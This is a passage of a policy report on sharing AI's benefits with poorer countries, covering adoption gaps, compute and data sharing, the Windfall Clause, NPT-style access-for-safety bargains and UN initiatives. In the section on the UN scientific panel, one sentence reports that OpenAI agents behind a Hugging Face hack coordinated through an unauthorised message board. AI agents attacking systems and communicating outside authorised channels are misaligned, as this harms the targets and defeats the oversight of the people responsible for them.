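| April–June 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

The figures come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). Those for the latest quarter come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

The gap in AI use between the North and the South has widened in every period, mainly because the North started higher. From the first half of 2025 to the spring of 2026, use grew by 26 per cent in the North and 24 per cent in the South. Microsoft wrote that adoption in the North grew nearly twice as fast in late 2025, which is true in percentage points (1.8 against 1.0) but not relative to the number of existing users.

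These estimates come from Microsoft's own usage data, adjusted for the devices and operating systems people use in each country. They are probably less reliable where most people go online by phone. The 2026 periods are also shorter, so they may miss some occasional users whom a six-month count would include.

Averages also hide large differences between countries. In the second quarter of 2026, the figure was 33 per cent in the United States and 13.4 per cent in Thailand, according to 凤凰网 and the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). An earlier edition, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, put some of the least developed countries below 10 per cent and estimated that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI.

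The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) lists those basics as electricity, an internet connection and simple digital skills. Dennis and colleagues report that only 37 per cent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, compared with around 90 per cent in Europe and the Americas. In one study of the region, 47 per cent of city dwellers but only 12 per cent of rural people had internet access. Microsoft found that people in Malawi and Laos use AI less than their countries' incomes and internet access would predict, probably because models handle their languages poorly.

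Compute is even more concentrated, and new construction will not soon change that. About three quarters of the data-centre capacity under construction worldwide in September 2025 was in the United States, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*.

### Three things to share

The table gives one scheme of each kind and the concerns of non-leading countries that it could ease.

| What changes hands | A scheme | Who pays | Concerns it could ease |
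|---|---|---|---|
| Development resources, such as chips, data and training | A $1 billion digital programme for Kenya, which Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced in 2024, with an innovation lab in Nairobi | The companies and their partners | Having no say in how models are made; a small share of the gains |
| Access to finished systems | Finance from the US Export-Import Bank for foreign buyers of American AI | The buyer, with credit backed by the US government | High prices |
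| Money | The Windfall Clause, a proposed promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits | The developer's shareholders | A small share of the gains |

None of these would give Kenya a say in how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its next model. Dennis and colleagues therefore also suggest sharing governance, by giving poorer countries a place in negotiations between governments over rules for AI. They cite a UN count showing that 118 countries took part in none of seven recent initiatives outside the UN.

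### Chips, data and training

Donors can share compute in two main ways. Several governments can pay for a common computing centre and give time on it to users who meet agreed criteria, much as physicists share the machines at CERN. Or a donor can pay part of a developer's cloud bill. Duke Deep Tech, reporting on a discussion of shared compute, says a shared pool helps poorer countries only if its rules are transparent and legitimate. Existing public schemes mostly serve researchers in the countries that fund them, such as the United States, Britain and EU members.

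Dennis and colleagues list the provider's ability to adjust or withdraw cloud credits as an advantage. This suits a donor whose budget changes, but it means the recipient can have its access cut, as with an API. Chips in a domestic data centre would be safer, but frontier states are reluctant to let others have many of them, and the recipient would have to find the electricity to run them.

Training people costs less, but they may move abroad. In 2022, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there. A programme that trains engineers but offers them no work at home could supply staff to American developers, so Dennis and colleagues want donors to support local jobs too.

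Data may be the easiest resource to share. Cohere's Aya project collected text in dozens of languages that AI developers had neglected and published it for anyone to use. Under one proposal, a public trust would license a country's data to developers and receive part of the revenue. This would bring in some money as well as better models, if developers wanted the data enough to pay for it.

A country with engineers, data and some chips can adapt an open-weight model and decide for itself what the model should do well. But these resources depend on each other. If a donor sends only chips, the recipient may lack the skills or the power supply to use them.

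### Cheaper access

In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which is at least a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country. For businesses that paid by the token, sending a million tokens to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and getting a million back cost about $18, which Dennis and colleagues put at 9 per cent of monthly GDP per head in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices per token were already falling quickly.

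Developers could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do for other services. Dennis and colleagues doubt that developers would cut prices by much, because some were losing money and customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could pay for access instead. Donors already subsidise vaccines for poorer countries through Gavi, an international alliance, but comparable support for AI has been tiny. For example, the US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023.

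Cheap API access would spread the gains from AI to more people, but suppliers and their governments could still cut it off. The government described earlier, whose 50,000 employees use €30,000 worth of AI a day, would save €6.75 million a year if a donor paid 90 per cent of the bill. It could use the money to hire more nurses, but an order like the one in June 2026 would stop the service within hours.

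The subsidy could even make the country more vulnerable. The donor would be another party that could end the arrangement, and the government would have less reason to pay for a fallback when the foreign model cost so little. To avoid this, a donor could instead subsidise an open-weight model run on domestic machines, or pay for both.

T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from the network of think tanks that advises the G7, calls access to AI "fragile and reversible". It recommends binding access rights, clauses that guarantee continuity, and infrastructure that countries share or govern jointly. A continuity clause that only the supplier signs would not bind the supplier's government, just as a commercial contract would not. Joint infrastructure looks more promising if it can run without a licence that one member's government controls.

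### A share of the money

Cash is the most flexible thing to share. A recipient government could spend it on AI subscriptions, but also on power lines or vaccines if those would do more good. Frontier states could tax their AI companies and use the revenue to increase foreign aid. The money could also go through an international fund. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), for example, proposes AI development funds under the UN and development banks.

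The sums per person would be small at first. If OpenAI and Anthropic gave up 1 per cent of their combined revenue, which was roughly $100 billion a year in August 2026, and a fund divided the money among the roughly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get

$1 billion ÷ 700 million ≈ $1.43 a year.

This would support a very poor person for perhaps a day or two. The fund could do more with the same billion by concentrating it. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed about $100 million, a tenth of that amount, to AI-driven development in Africa.

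In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose that developers make a binding promise now to give away part of their profits if these ever become enormous. They think American company law allows this, partly because signing would cost a company little in expectation, given how unlikely such profits are.

The payment depends on a company's annual profit before tax, as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The illustrative rates work like tax brackets, so each applies only to the profit within its band:

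- 0 per cent on profit up to 0.1 per cent of world product;
- 1 per cent on profit between 0.1 and 1 per cent;
- 20 per cent on profit between 1 and 10 per cent;
- 50 per cent on anything above that.

If world product is about $120 trillion, an assumed round figure, a company pays nothing until its annual profit passes $120 billion. Anthropic was still making a loss in the third quarter of 2026, so it would owe nothing. It would still owe nothing if all its revenue, which was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, were profit. With a profit margin of 20 per cent, it would need annual revenue of $600 billion, over seven times the October rate, to reach the threshold.

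| Annual profit | Share of world product | Payment | Payment per person in extreme poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $81 billion | 0.07% | Nothing | Nothing |
| $200 billion | 0.17% | $0.8 billion | $1.14 |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | $15 |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $251 billion | $358 |

For comparison, Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 per cent of world economic output, and O'Keefe and colleagues place only one company, the oil company Saudi Aramco, above the first threshold. The clause therefore insures against an extreme future, and would do nothing for Malawi in the next few years unless AI profits grew exceptionally fast.

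The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* mainly criticizes the clause for taking effect only after AI has concentrated a great deal of wealth. Lower thresholds would trigger payments sooner, but they would also give developers much more reason not to sign.

OpenAI's early history suggests that even a high cap on profits can make it harder to attract investors. It originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their stake, with anything above that going to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues cite 2024 reports that it planned to drop this structure to attract investors. They found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to share profits above a threshold.

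They also discuss an "AI Growth Bond", under which a public body would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The body would benefit as the companies grew, without waiting for a windfall. But someone would have to pay for the shares, and loss-making companies seldom pay dividends.

### Five objections

Dennis and colleagues discuss five objections that apply to all these schemes. One is that benefit sharing may be redundant, because companies want customers everywhere. By January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries, and people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2. Microsoft's figures give this objection some support, since the percentage growth in use has been almost as high in the South as in the North.

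That is a good argument against subsidising chatbots for people who are already online and can pay, but a poor one against helping people who are offline or cannot pay. No AI company will make money by running a power line to a village with few customers. Wider use also does not by itself give a country a share of the profits or control over supply.

Benefit sharing may also be very hard to achieve, because those who would have to pay can refuse. Rich countries have long had a UN target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, but only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), the obstacles to benefiting from AI also "run much deeper than access alone", so an international body would have to support education, infrastructure and local businesses as well, at great expense.

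Dennis and colleagues would start with measures that don't need a broad international agreement, such as internet infrastructure and AI tools for particular jobs in health or farming. A fibre cable is useful even if AI proves less useful than expected, because it also carries payments and school lessons. Donors are more likely to keep funding projects that show early results than a global scheme whose rules they are still negotiating.

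The third objection is about safety. Wider access to powerful models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. Sharing chips and know-how could also create more frontier developers, who might cut back on safety tests to keep up with one another.

Suppliers can reduce these dangers by offering a model only through an API, with limits on what users may do. Cloud companies can check whether customers are using shared chips to train something dangerous. But these controls work because the supplier can refuse or stop a request, so the safest ways to share a powerful model leave the recipient most exposed to being cut off. This conflict between safety and secure access is much milder for older or narrower models. Sharing a tool that identifies crop diseases helps few attackers, and publishing a model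 no better than those already openly available adds little risk.

Geopolitics could limit sharing the most at the time when AI is most important. The United States had already restricted exports of advanced chips, and in June 2026 it restricted models as well. A frontier state may also fear that diverting chips from its leading developers would slow them. A slowdown could hurt poorer countries too if it delayed new medicines. Some researchers would welcome a slower pace, because it would allow more time for safety work.

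Rivalry also gives frontier states reasons to share. China made "shared benefits" one of the principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative, and American officials have promoted exports of US AI to counter Chinese influence. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the United States could use money, or monitored access to its best models, to draw other states into a coalition on safe development. A country that both powers want as a partner may get better offers from each.

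*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) is less hopeful. It compares such sharing to foreign aid as a form of soft power, and warns that poorer countries will feel pressure to choose a side. The draft American letter about Pax Silica, which told members not to join conflicting initiatives, suggests this worry is justified.

Benefit sharing can also be used to coerce countries. A frontier state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then relax the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could supply a model for years, then threaten to withdraw it once hospitals and ministries relied on it. Wiaterek and Snoeij note that sharing agreements in other fields have rarely changed who holds power. Poorer countries that provide genetic material for research, for instance, usually do not get a fair share of the resulting medical products.

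Dennis and colleagues want suppliers to make commitments that are hard to break, and recipients to help design the schemes. Recipients can also protect themselves by preferring help that the giver cannot take back. A supplier cannot threaten to withdraw an installed cable, a downloaded model or money already spent the way it can threaten to cut off an API. Wiaterek and Snoeij think a large buyer could help too, and suggest that India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market, might demand better terms. It is uncertain whether India would also bargain for its neighbours.

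### The Oxford Martin framework

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and access to them, "under conditions of safety". The framework, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in December 2025, has three pillars: redistributing economic gains; transferring technology and building local capacity; and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what poorer countries need to have in place before they can benefit.

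A country could expect money, training and useful models, but not a model that would help someone make a pathogen. This is sensible, and making sharing conditional on safety rules could also encourage frontier states to take part.

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) describes more specific ideas from a workshop behind the framework:

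- Public AI infrastructure would offer open models, datasets in many languages and shared software that countries could adapt. India's public supercomputers could host the first hub, and Nigeria's open multilingual model, N-ATLAS, is an early example of what such a system might offer.
- Researchers led by poorer countries would review the benefits and harms of AI after its release, including disinformation, biometric surveillance and the exploitation of people who label training data.
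- Developers would license technology on easier terms or put patents into a common pool, as some drug companies have done with life-saving medicines.
- Countries would form coalitions around a shared need, such as computing power or skills, instead of dividing into North and South.

The review would help with harms from models that a country cannot inspect, which money and cheap access do not address. It would cost little compared with a data centre. But reviewers can only describe the harm they see in use. They would still need the developer's cooperation, or a regulator with legal powers, to find out what caused it.

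Patent pools would probably achieve less for frontier AI than for medicines. A manufacturer with a licence and the right instructions can make a drug, but a patent licence doesn't give a country the most valuable parts of a frontier model, which are its weights and the developer's unpublished methods. Public infrastructure built on open models avoids that problem, although its hubs would still need imported chips.

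Governments would also have to agree on which capabilities are too dangerous to share. Few would object to withholding help with biological weapons. Agreeing on hacking would be harder, because a hospital in Nairobi needs to find the same flaws in its software that a criminal is looking for. A strict ban on sharing models that can find these flaws would weaken the hospital's defences, much as the June order weakened Europe's cyber defences.

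One compromise is to give vetted defenders access through an API without publishing the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This would count as benefit sharing only if those defenders included organisations in poorer countries and the supplier's government were not the only one choosing them.

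## Could countries trade safety commitments for guaranteed access?

Frontier states would have more reason to share AI if they got something in return. Several researchers propose a trade in which frontier states provide models, computing power or protection, and other countries accept safety rules, inspections or limits on dangerous development. Most of these proposals borrow from the bargain governments made over nuclear technology in the 1960s.

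### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they kept this promise. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promised in return to help others use nuclear technology peacefully and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

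IAEA inspectors compare the nuclear material a country declares with what they find in its plants. Members of the treaty may export nuclear material and specialised equipment only under IAEA safeguards, so a country that refuses inspection has trouble fuelling a reactor. This system took a long time to build. The agency was founded in 1957, but Belfield notes that it agreed its model for inspections only thirteen years later.

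Inspectors can verify whether a country has diverted uranium, but nobody is assigned to verify whether the nuclear powers share enough technology or negotiate seriously. The main check on them is a conference every five years, which decides by consensus. In May 2026 it failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), negotiators had already weakened or removed passages on the urgency of disarmament and the expansion of arsenals. The last draft then failed over its wording on Iran.

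Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned these powers that they were wrong to expect other countries to keep their side of the bargain even so.

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, says that many developing countries also think they got too little peaceful nuclear technology. The state-run newspaper Iran Daily complains that countries pursuing peaceful programmes have met with distrust. At the May conference, the United States replied that Iran had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose.

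Despite these complaints, the treaty has lasted more than half a century, and only a few countries have built nuclear weapons since it was signed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. But governments negotiating over AI know this history, and Stauffacher thinks they will believe a promise of access only if it is "real, funded, and early".

### The main AI versions

*Chips for Peace* proposes a direct counterpart to the nuclear bargain (O'Keefe, 2024). *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes four possible bodies, including the Frontier AI Collaborative. Belfield proposes an inspection agency and an agreement on chips, as well as the American-led development project discussed earlier. Dennis and colleagues discuss a looser approach, in which the United States uses benefit sharing to win support for its own goals.

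| Proposal | Members | What they promise | What they get | Penalty for breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | The United States and democratic allies at first, then most states willing to follow the rules | To regulate frontier AI at home, share benefits and keep dangerous AI from non-members | Cheaper models, reserved inference, help with adapting models, training or cash | Expulsion, and loss of frontier chips and software |
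| Frontier AI Collaborative | Governments, perhaps with companies and non-profits | Possibly stricter regulation or limits on military AI | Models that the Collaborative buys or develops | Possible exclusion |
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Probably American allies, without China | To meet safety standards and accept monitoring of large data centres | The most advanced chips, and help with skills and computing | No new advanced chips until the country complies |
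| American strategic benefit sharing | Countries that Washington chooses | Whatever Washington negotiates, such as safety rules or export controls | Chips, models or investment | Washington can withdraw the benefits |

O'Keefe's safety rules would cover only AI that could contribute to a global catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a pathogen. Members would keep their own rules for everything else, including hospital software. A central organisation would write the standards, and governments would put them into national law. The organisation's experts would inspect members, members would review one another, and powerful states would use their intelligence services to look for cheating.

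O'Keefe wants recipient countries to help design the scheme from the start, partly because China may offer them technology with fewer conditions. The penalties would still be unequal, because losing access to frontier chips and software would seriously hurt Kenya or Brazil, but other members could hardly expel the United States from a system that depends on American companies.

The Collaborative would work more like Gavi, the vaccine alliance. It would pool members' money, negotiate access with developers and pay for models that suit neglected countries. Its members could also use advanced models to repair critical software before attackers found the flaws. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* acknowledges that a model good enough for this work would also be dangerous if misused.

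The same paper describes a separate standards organisation and suggests that countries could refuse AI imports from states it had not certified, as they refuse flights from states that fail aviation standards. Importing countries would then help enforce the standards. If enough of them took part, a frontier state with weak safety rules could lose customers.

Under Belfield's proposal, chip exporters could enforce the rules by refusing new orders, because chips go out of date quickly and a country cannot stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. Exporters would register each advanced chip and audit a random selection. With later chips, inspectors could help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply, which would arrive late if somebody had moved the chip to another continent. The rules would not cover the chips in phones and laptops, or most other chips.

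The closest existing arrangement is probably the American deal with the United Arab Emirates, which got advanced chips after accepting export controls and limits on its work with China. The American think tank CNAS (2025) recommends continuing such partnerships in the Gulf, with safeguards to stop the partners from overtaking the United States in compute. Conditions like these may prevent theft or smuggling, but their main purpose is to protect the American lead, so a country that accepts them does not necessarily make AI safer.

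### What can a country without frontier AI offer?

Several countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as Japan and West Germany, could have built nuclear weapons, so their promise not to was valuable. Most countries cannot build a frontier AI model, so the United States and China would gain little from their promise not to build one.

Some countries have other things to offer. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea can help control the supply of chips and chipmaking machines. A country with cheap electricity can refuse to host data centres for developers trying to avoid safety rules elsewhere. Many others can mainly offer political support, which matters more if the United States and China are competing for it.

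Stauffacher's own proposal would require very little of most countries. Its binding rules would apply only to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 operations and had capabilities well beyond those of earlier systems. Governments would keep control of nearly everything else. The same agreement would also cover access. Stauffacher wants experts to review the threshold regularly, because a fixed amount of compute indicates capability less reliably as training gets more efficient.

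### When would joining be worthwhile?

A simple test can show what a government has to weigh. A country gains by joining if

p × V + S > C + O

where V is the value of the promised access, p is the chance that the supplier keeps its promise, S is the value of the extra safety, C is the cost of complying, and O is the value of the options the country gives up. V should include only what the country could not get without joining. If it can already download a nearly equivalent model, V is small.

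Suppose a middle-income country makes these estimates for one year. The numbers are invented.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Value of access (V) | €600 million |
| Chance that the supplier keeps its promise (p) | 90% |
| Extra safety (S) | €60 million |
| Inspections, security and legal work (C) | €100 million |
| Options given up, such as Chinese systems or a domestic project (O) | €350 million |

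The expected benefit is 0.9 × 600 + 60 = €600 million, against a cost of €450 million, so the country joins. Then the supplier's government cuts off an ally's access for a few weeks, and the country lowers its estimate of p to 60 per cent. The expected benefit falls to 0.6 × 600 + 60 = €420 million, and the country stays out, although neither the technology nor the terms have changed. For joining to be worthwhile, the chance that the supplier will keep its promise must be at least 65 per cent.

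The test is still too kind to the bargain, because it treats a broken promise as worth nothing. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country which had planned on the benefits could end up more vulnerable than before. If its hospitals and ministries would lose €300 million from a sudden withdrawal, the expected benefit becomes

p × 600 + 60 − (1 − p) × 300

and the country needs a p of about 77 per cent.

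The €60 million for safety may also be too high. A small country benefits when others regulate dangerous AI, whether or not it joins, so it should count only the safety its own membership adds, which could be close to zero. This gives countries a reason to leave regulation to others, and Dennis and colleagues see access as a way to counter that incentive.

Countries also have to trust that promises will last. A promise with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year has only a 59 per cent chance of surviving five. American policy has recently changed much faster than that. A January 2025 rule gave close allies preferential access to chips, but within four months the next administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). A country that had planned its data centres around that rule would have had to start again.

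### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Model weights are harder for inspectors to track than uranium, because anyone who has them can copy them in minutes and hide the copy on an ordinary storage drive. Belfield answers that training a frontier model takes very large data centres, which are easier to find. He expected training runs of up to 10^29 operations by 2030, using about five gigawatts of power.

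That answer looks weaker now that developers can do more with less compute. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours, so 10,000 chips could finish it in about four months. The chips would need perhaps 15 megawatts, so they could be hidden in an ordinary commercial data centre. Inspectors could still trace the purchase of 10,000 advanced chips, but they would also have to find out what the owner was using them for.

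The governments that signed the NPT directly controlled most of the technology it covered, whereas private companies own the best AI models. The US government could promise not to block Anthropic's exports, but Anthropic could still retire a model, raise its price or decide that serving a country was not worth the effort. A treaty would therefore need contracts with developers, or a law requiring them to supply member countries. O'Keefe also worries that governments will enforce the safety rules too leniently against their national champions.

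A cut-off can also take effect faster with AI than with nuclear fuel. A reactor can usually run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, which gives its owner time to negotiate or find another supplier, whereas Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within five hours.

Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate for AI than for nuclear technology. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons usually need around 90 per cent, so inspectors can check the enrichment level. Even so, governments have argued about Iran's nuclear programme for more than twenty years. No comparable threshold separates an AI model that repairs a hospital's software from one that attacks it, and often the same model can do both.

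The nuclear system has also survived several failures. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI may leave no room for failure, because a single system much more capable than humans could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, wherever someone builds it. The draft treaty would therefore deny non-members access to technology that could lead to such a system. If this argument is right, the agreement would have to include nearly every country with advanced chips, which would give reluctant countries considerable bargaining power.

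Cut-offs in access would be easier to detect than under the NPT. An international body could send test questions to a model from each member country every few minutes and publish any interruption. Simon Willison's script did roughly this on the night that Fable 5 went offline. Frontier states could not hide a cut-off, though they could still argue about whether they had shared enough.

### Making the promise harder to break

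Governments could write access into a treaty, with a minimum notice period before any supplier could reduce it. Even the NPT lets a country leave after three months' notice, but that would have been far better than the few hours' warning in June. The treaty would work better if Congress also barred the Commerce Department by law from restricting members' access without that notice. But an emergency exception seems unavoidable, and a president could use it much as Lutnick used export law.

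The larger problem is getting the United States to sign. It accepts voluntary coordination on AI but rejects binding global governance, according to Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads*. A narrower agreement with a few allies is more plausible, though it would leave out most of the countries with the least access now.

Suppliers could instead deposit copies of their models in secure data centres in several countries. The Collaborative could manage the copies, and members could start using them if a supplier cut them off. The IAEA already keeps a similar reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that lose their supply for political reasons.

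Choosing which models to deposit would be hard. A model that open-weight models already match would add little danger, but countries could download an equivalent for free. The newest models would be the most useful, but they are also the ones a frontier state most fears having stolen. Governments might settle on models a few months old, locked so that they run only after an agreed number of members approve.

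Belfield describes "multiparty control", in which chips would start a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature, so each would have a veto. Engineers might adapt the idea so that no single government could switch off a shared data centre. But he also describes chips that slow down or stop unless the supplier keeps renewing a digital certificate. This would help to enforce safety rules, but it would also let the supplier cut off a country's access even to chips located in that country.

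Some proposals would have countries share control of AI development. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the United States and China should jointly back one leading laboratory. That might reduce their fear of each other, but other countries would depend on two governments with less reason to compete for their support. A jointly built model would protect a non-leading country only if that country shared control of it.

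Staged delivery may be the most practical remedy. A supplier could start with things it cannot easily take back, such as power lines, training, money or downloadable models, and add access to newer systems as the recipient passed inspections. In the example above, suppose that €200 million of the €600 million in benefits came in such a form. Even with only a 60 per cent chance of receiving the rest, the country could expect

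200 + 0.6 × 400 + 60 = €500 million,

which is again more than the €450 million cost.

Frontier states may resist this because, as O'Keefe warns, a recipient could break the agreement and keep the chips or weights it had received. The supplier wants to be able to withdraw benefits if the recipient breaks the agreement, while the recipient wants to keep them if the supplier does. Power lines and trained nurses are good benefits to start with because a country that keeps them after leaving the agreement cannot use them to train a dangerous model.

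### Would the bargain fix the present hierarchy in place?

The NPT divided the world into countries that may have nuclear weapons and countries that may not. Belfield accepts that critics could say his chip agreement creates a similar divide, and expects large buyers such as Saudi Arabia to resent it. Stauffacher warns that most countries will reject binding rules if the leaders appear to be "pulling up the ladder". A country that accepted limits on its own AI development would also depend even more on its suppliers. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* points out that suppliers can restrict service or hold back their best models.

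The main reply is that the uncontrolled spread of advanced AI would hurt weaker countries too. A pathogen made with AI would cross borders, and a poor country would have fewer laboratories and hospital beds to cope with it. Criminals with a powerful hacking model might choose a hospital system with three security engineers over an American bank with hundreds. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* adds that countries cannot fully protect themselves with national rules, because AI developed or misused elsewhere can still harm them.

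This is a strong argument for controlling the most dangerous capabilities, but it does not justify letting the countries that already have them write all the rules. In one respect the AI proposals are even less equal than the NPT, because the nuclear powers promised to work towards giving up their weapons, while neither O'Keefe nor Belfield asks frontier states to give up their lead. But both would make frontier states accept safety rules at home, which could benefit everyone.

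Okolo and Raji (2026) call for both meaningful participation in AI governance and a redistribution of resources. In an access agreement, participation could mean giving recipients votes on which capabilities to restrict and on whether a supplier has broken its promise.

Recipients should also avoid permanent agreements. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely and lost the chance to make renewal depend on progress towards disarmament. An AI agreement could expire every few years unless both suppliers and recipients voted to renew it. Frontier states would then have to keep providing access for the safety rules to stay in force.

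## What have governments agreed on shared access so far?

No group of governments has yet traded safety commitments for guaranteed access to AI. Governments have agreed to meet every year at the UN, appointed a scientific panel and endorsed several declarations. China has also recruited members for a new international organisation. These efforts have attracted very little money so far.

| Initiative | Who takes part | What they promised | Delivered by early December 2026 | Does it cover frontier models? |
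|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members may attend; 163 delegations did | A yearly discussion | One session and an 18-page summary | As a topic only |
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | Yearly reports | A preliminary report and short briefs | It studies their risks |
| UN Global Fund on AI | No known donor | A target of $3 billion | Nothing publicly reported | No: skills, data and computing |
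| New Delhi summit declaration | More than 80 countries | Voluntary sharing of tools and experience | The texts; little sign of large shared resources | No access rights |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | Training, common standards, open-source projects | A signed agreement, which China has ratified | No guaranteed supply |
| China's own pledges | Developing countries | 5,000 training places, regional centres, weather warnings | No public total yet | No |
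| Regional projects | Groups of African, Latin American and Southeast Asian countries | Funds, shared data and regional models | Some models, but no clear case of a large shared AI cluster | No |

### The UN's forum and its scientific panel

The General Assembly set up the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the session drew more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers.

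The Dialogue's mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". It cannot make rules. After the Geneva session, the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw governments converging on four points: AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need to cooperate. The summary calls "access to relevant technologies and resources" essential but does not commit anyone to providing it.

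The second session is due in New York in May 2027, under co-chairs from South Korea and from Saint Kitts and Nevis. The co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on the main issues, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). It points out that including every country gives the UN its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything substantial.

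The United States is one obstacle. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The New York session is therefore unlikely to produce obligations for American developers.

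The scientific panel has been more useful so far. According to IT-Online, its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and warned in their preliminary report that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. In September, according to the Center on International Cooperation, the panel reported that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face hack had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. This gave governments without a testing institute an independent account of an incident they could not have investigated themselves. But the panel's task is to assess existing research, so it cannot make a developer hand over a model or its internal test results.

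In November the panel published advice on what countries need to benefit from AI, which the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises. Developing frontier models is only one route, and tools designed for specific tasks in health and farming have already brought documented benefits. Models still perform much worse in many neglected languages, and in some of them users can get around the safety protections more easily. The panel suggests that countries develop their own tests with native speakers. A small country could afford to do this and would learn things about a foreign model that the developer may never have checked.

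### Three billion dollars, so far without donors

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. He said AI's future must not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires" (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). He also said $3 billion was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue (South Asian Herald, 2026), which is true only of the very largest companies.

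No government or company seems to have publicly pledged money to the fund by early December. Guterres is stepping down after ten years in office (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*), so his successor will have to decide whether to keep asking for contributions.

If donors paid in full, the fund's $3 billion would rent about 114,000 advanced chips for one year at $3 per chip-hour, roughly one cluster of the size that frontier developers now use. That could not keep poorer countries at the frontier. But divided equally among 130 developing countries, the money would give each about $23 million, which by Woodward and Rogoyski's estimates is enough to adapt an open-weight model to local languages and run a modest testing team for about a year.

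Private money has arrived faster. In September the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion over two years to train models on local languages and improve AI tools for health, schools and small farmers. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality*, notes that the foundation is less focused on funding safeguards. The pledge is a third of the UN's target, but the foundation will choose the projects without a vote by recipient governments.

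### What the New Delhi summit produced

More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. It refers to a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI and to two shared collections. The Global AI Impact Commons is meant to gather successful uses of AI that other countries can copy, and the Trusted AI Commons is meant to gather tools and benchmarks for making AI systems safer.

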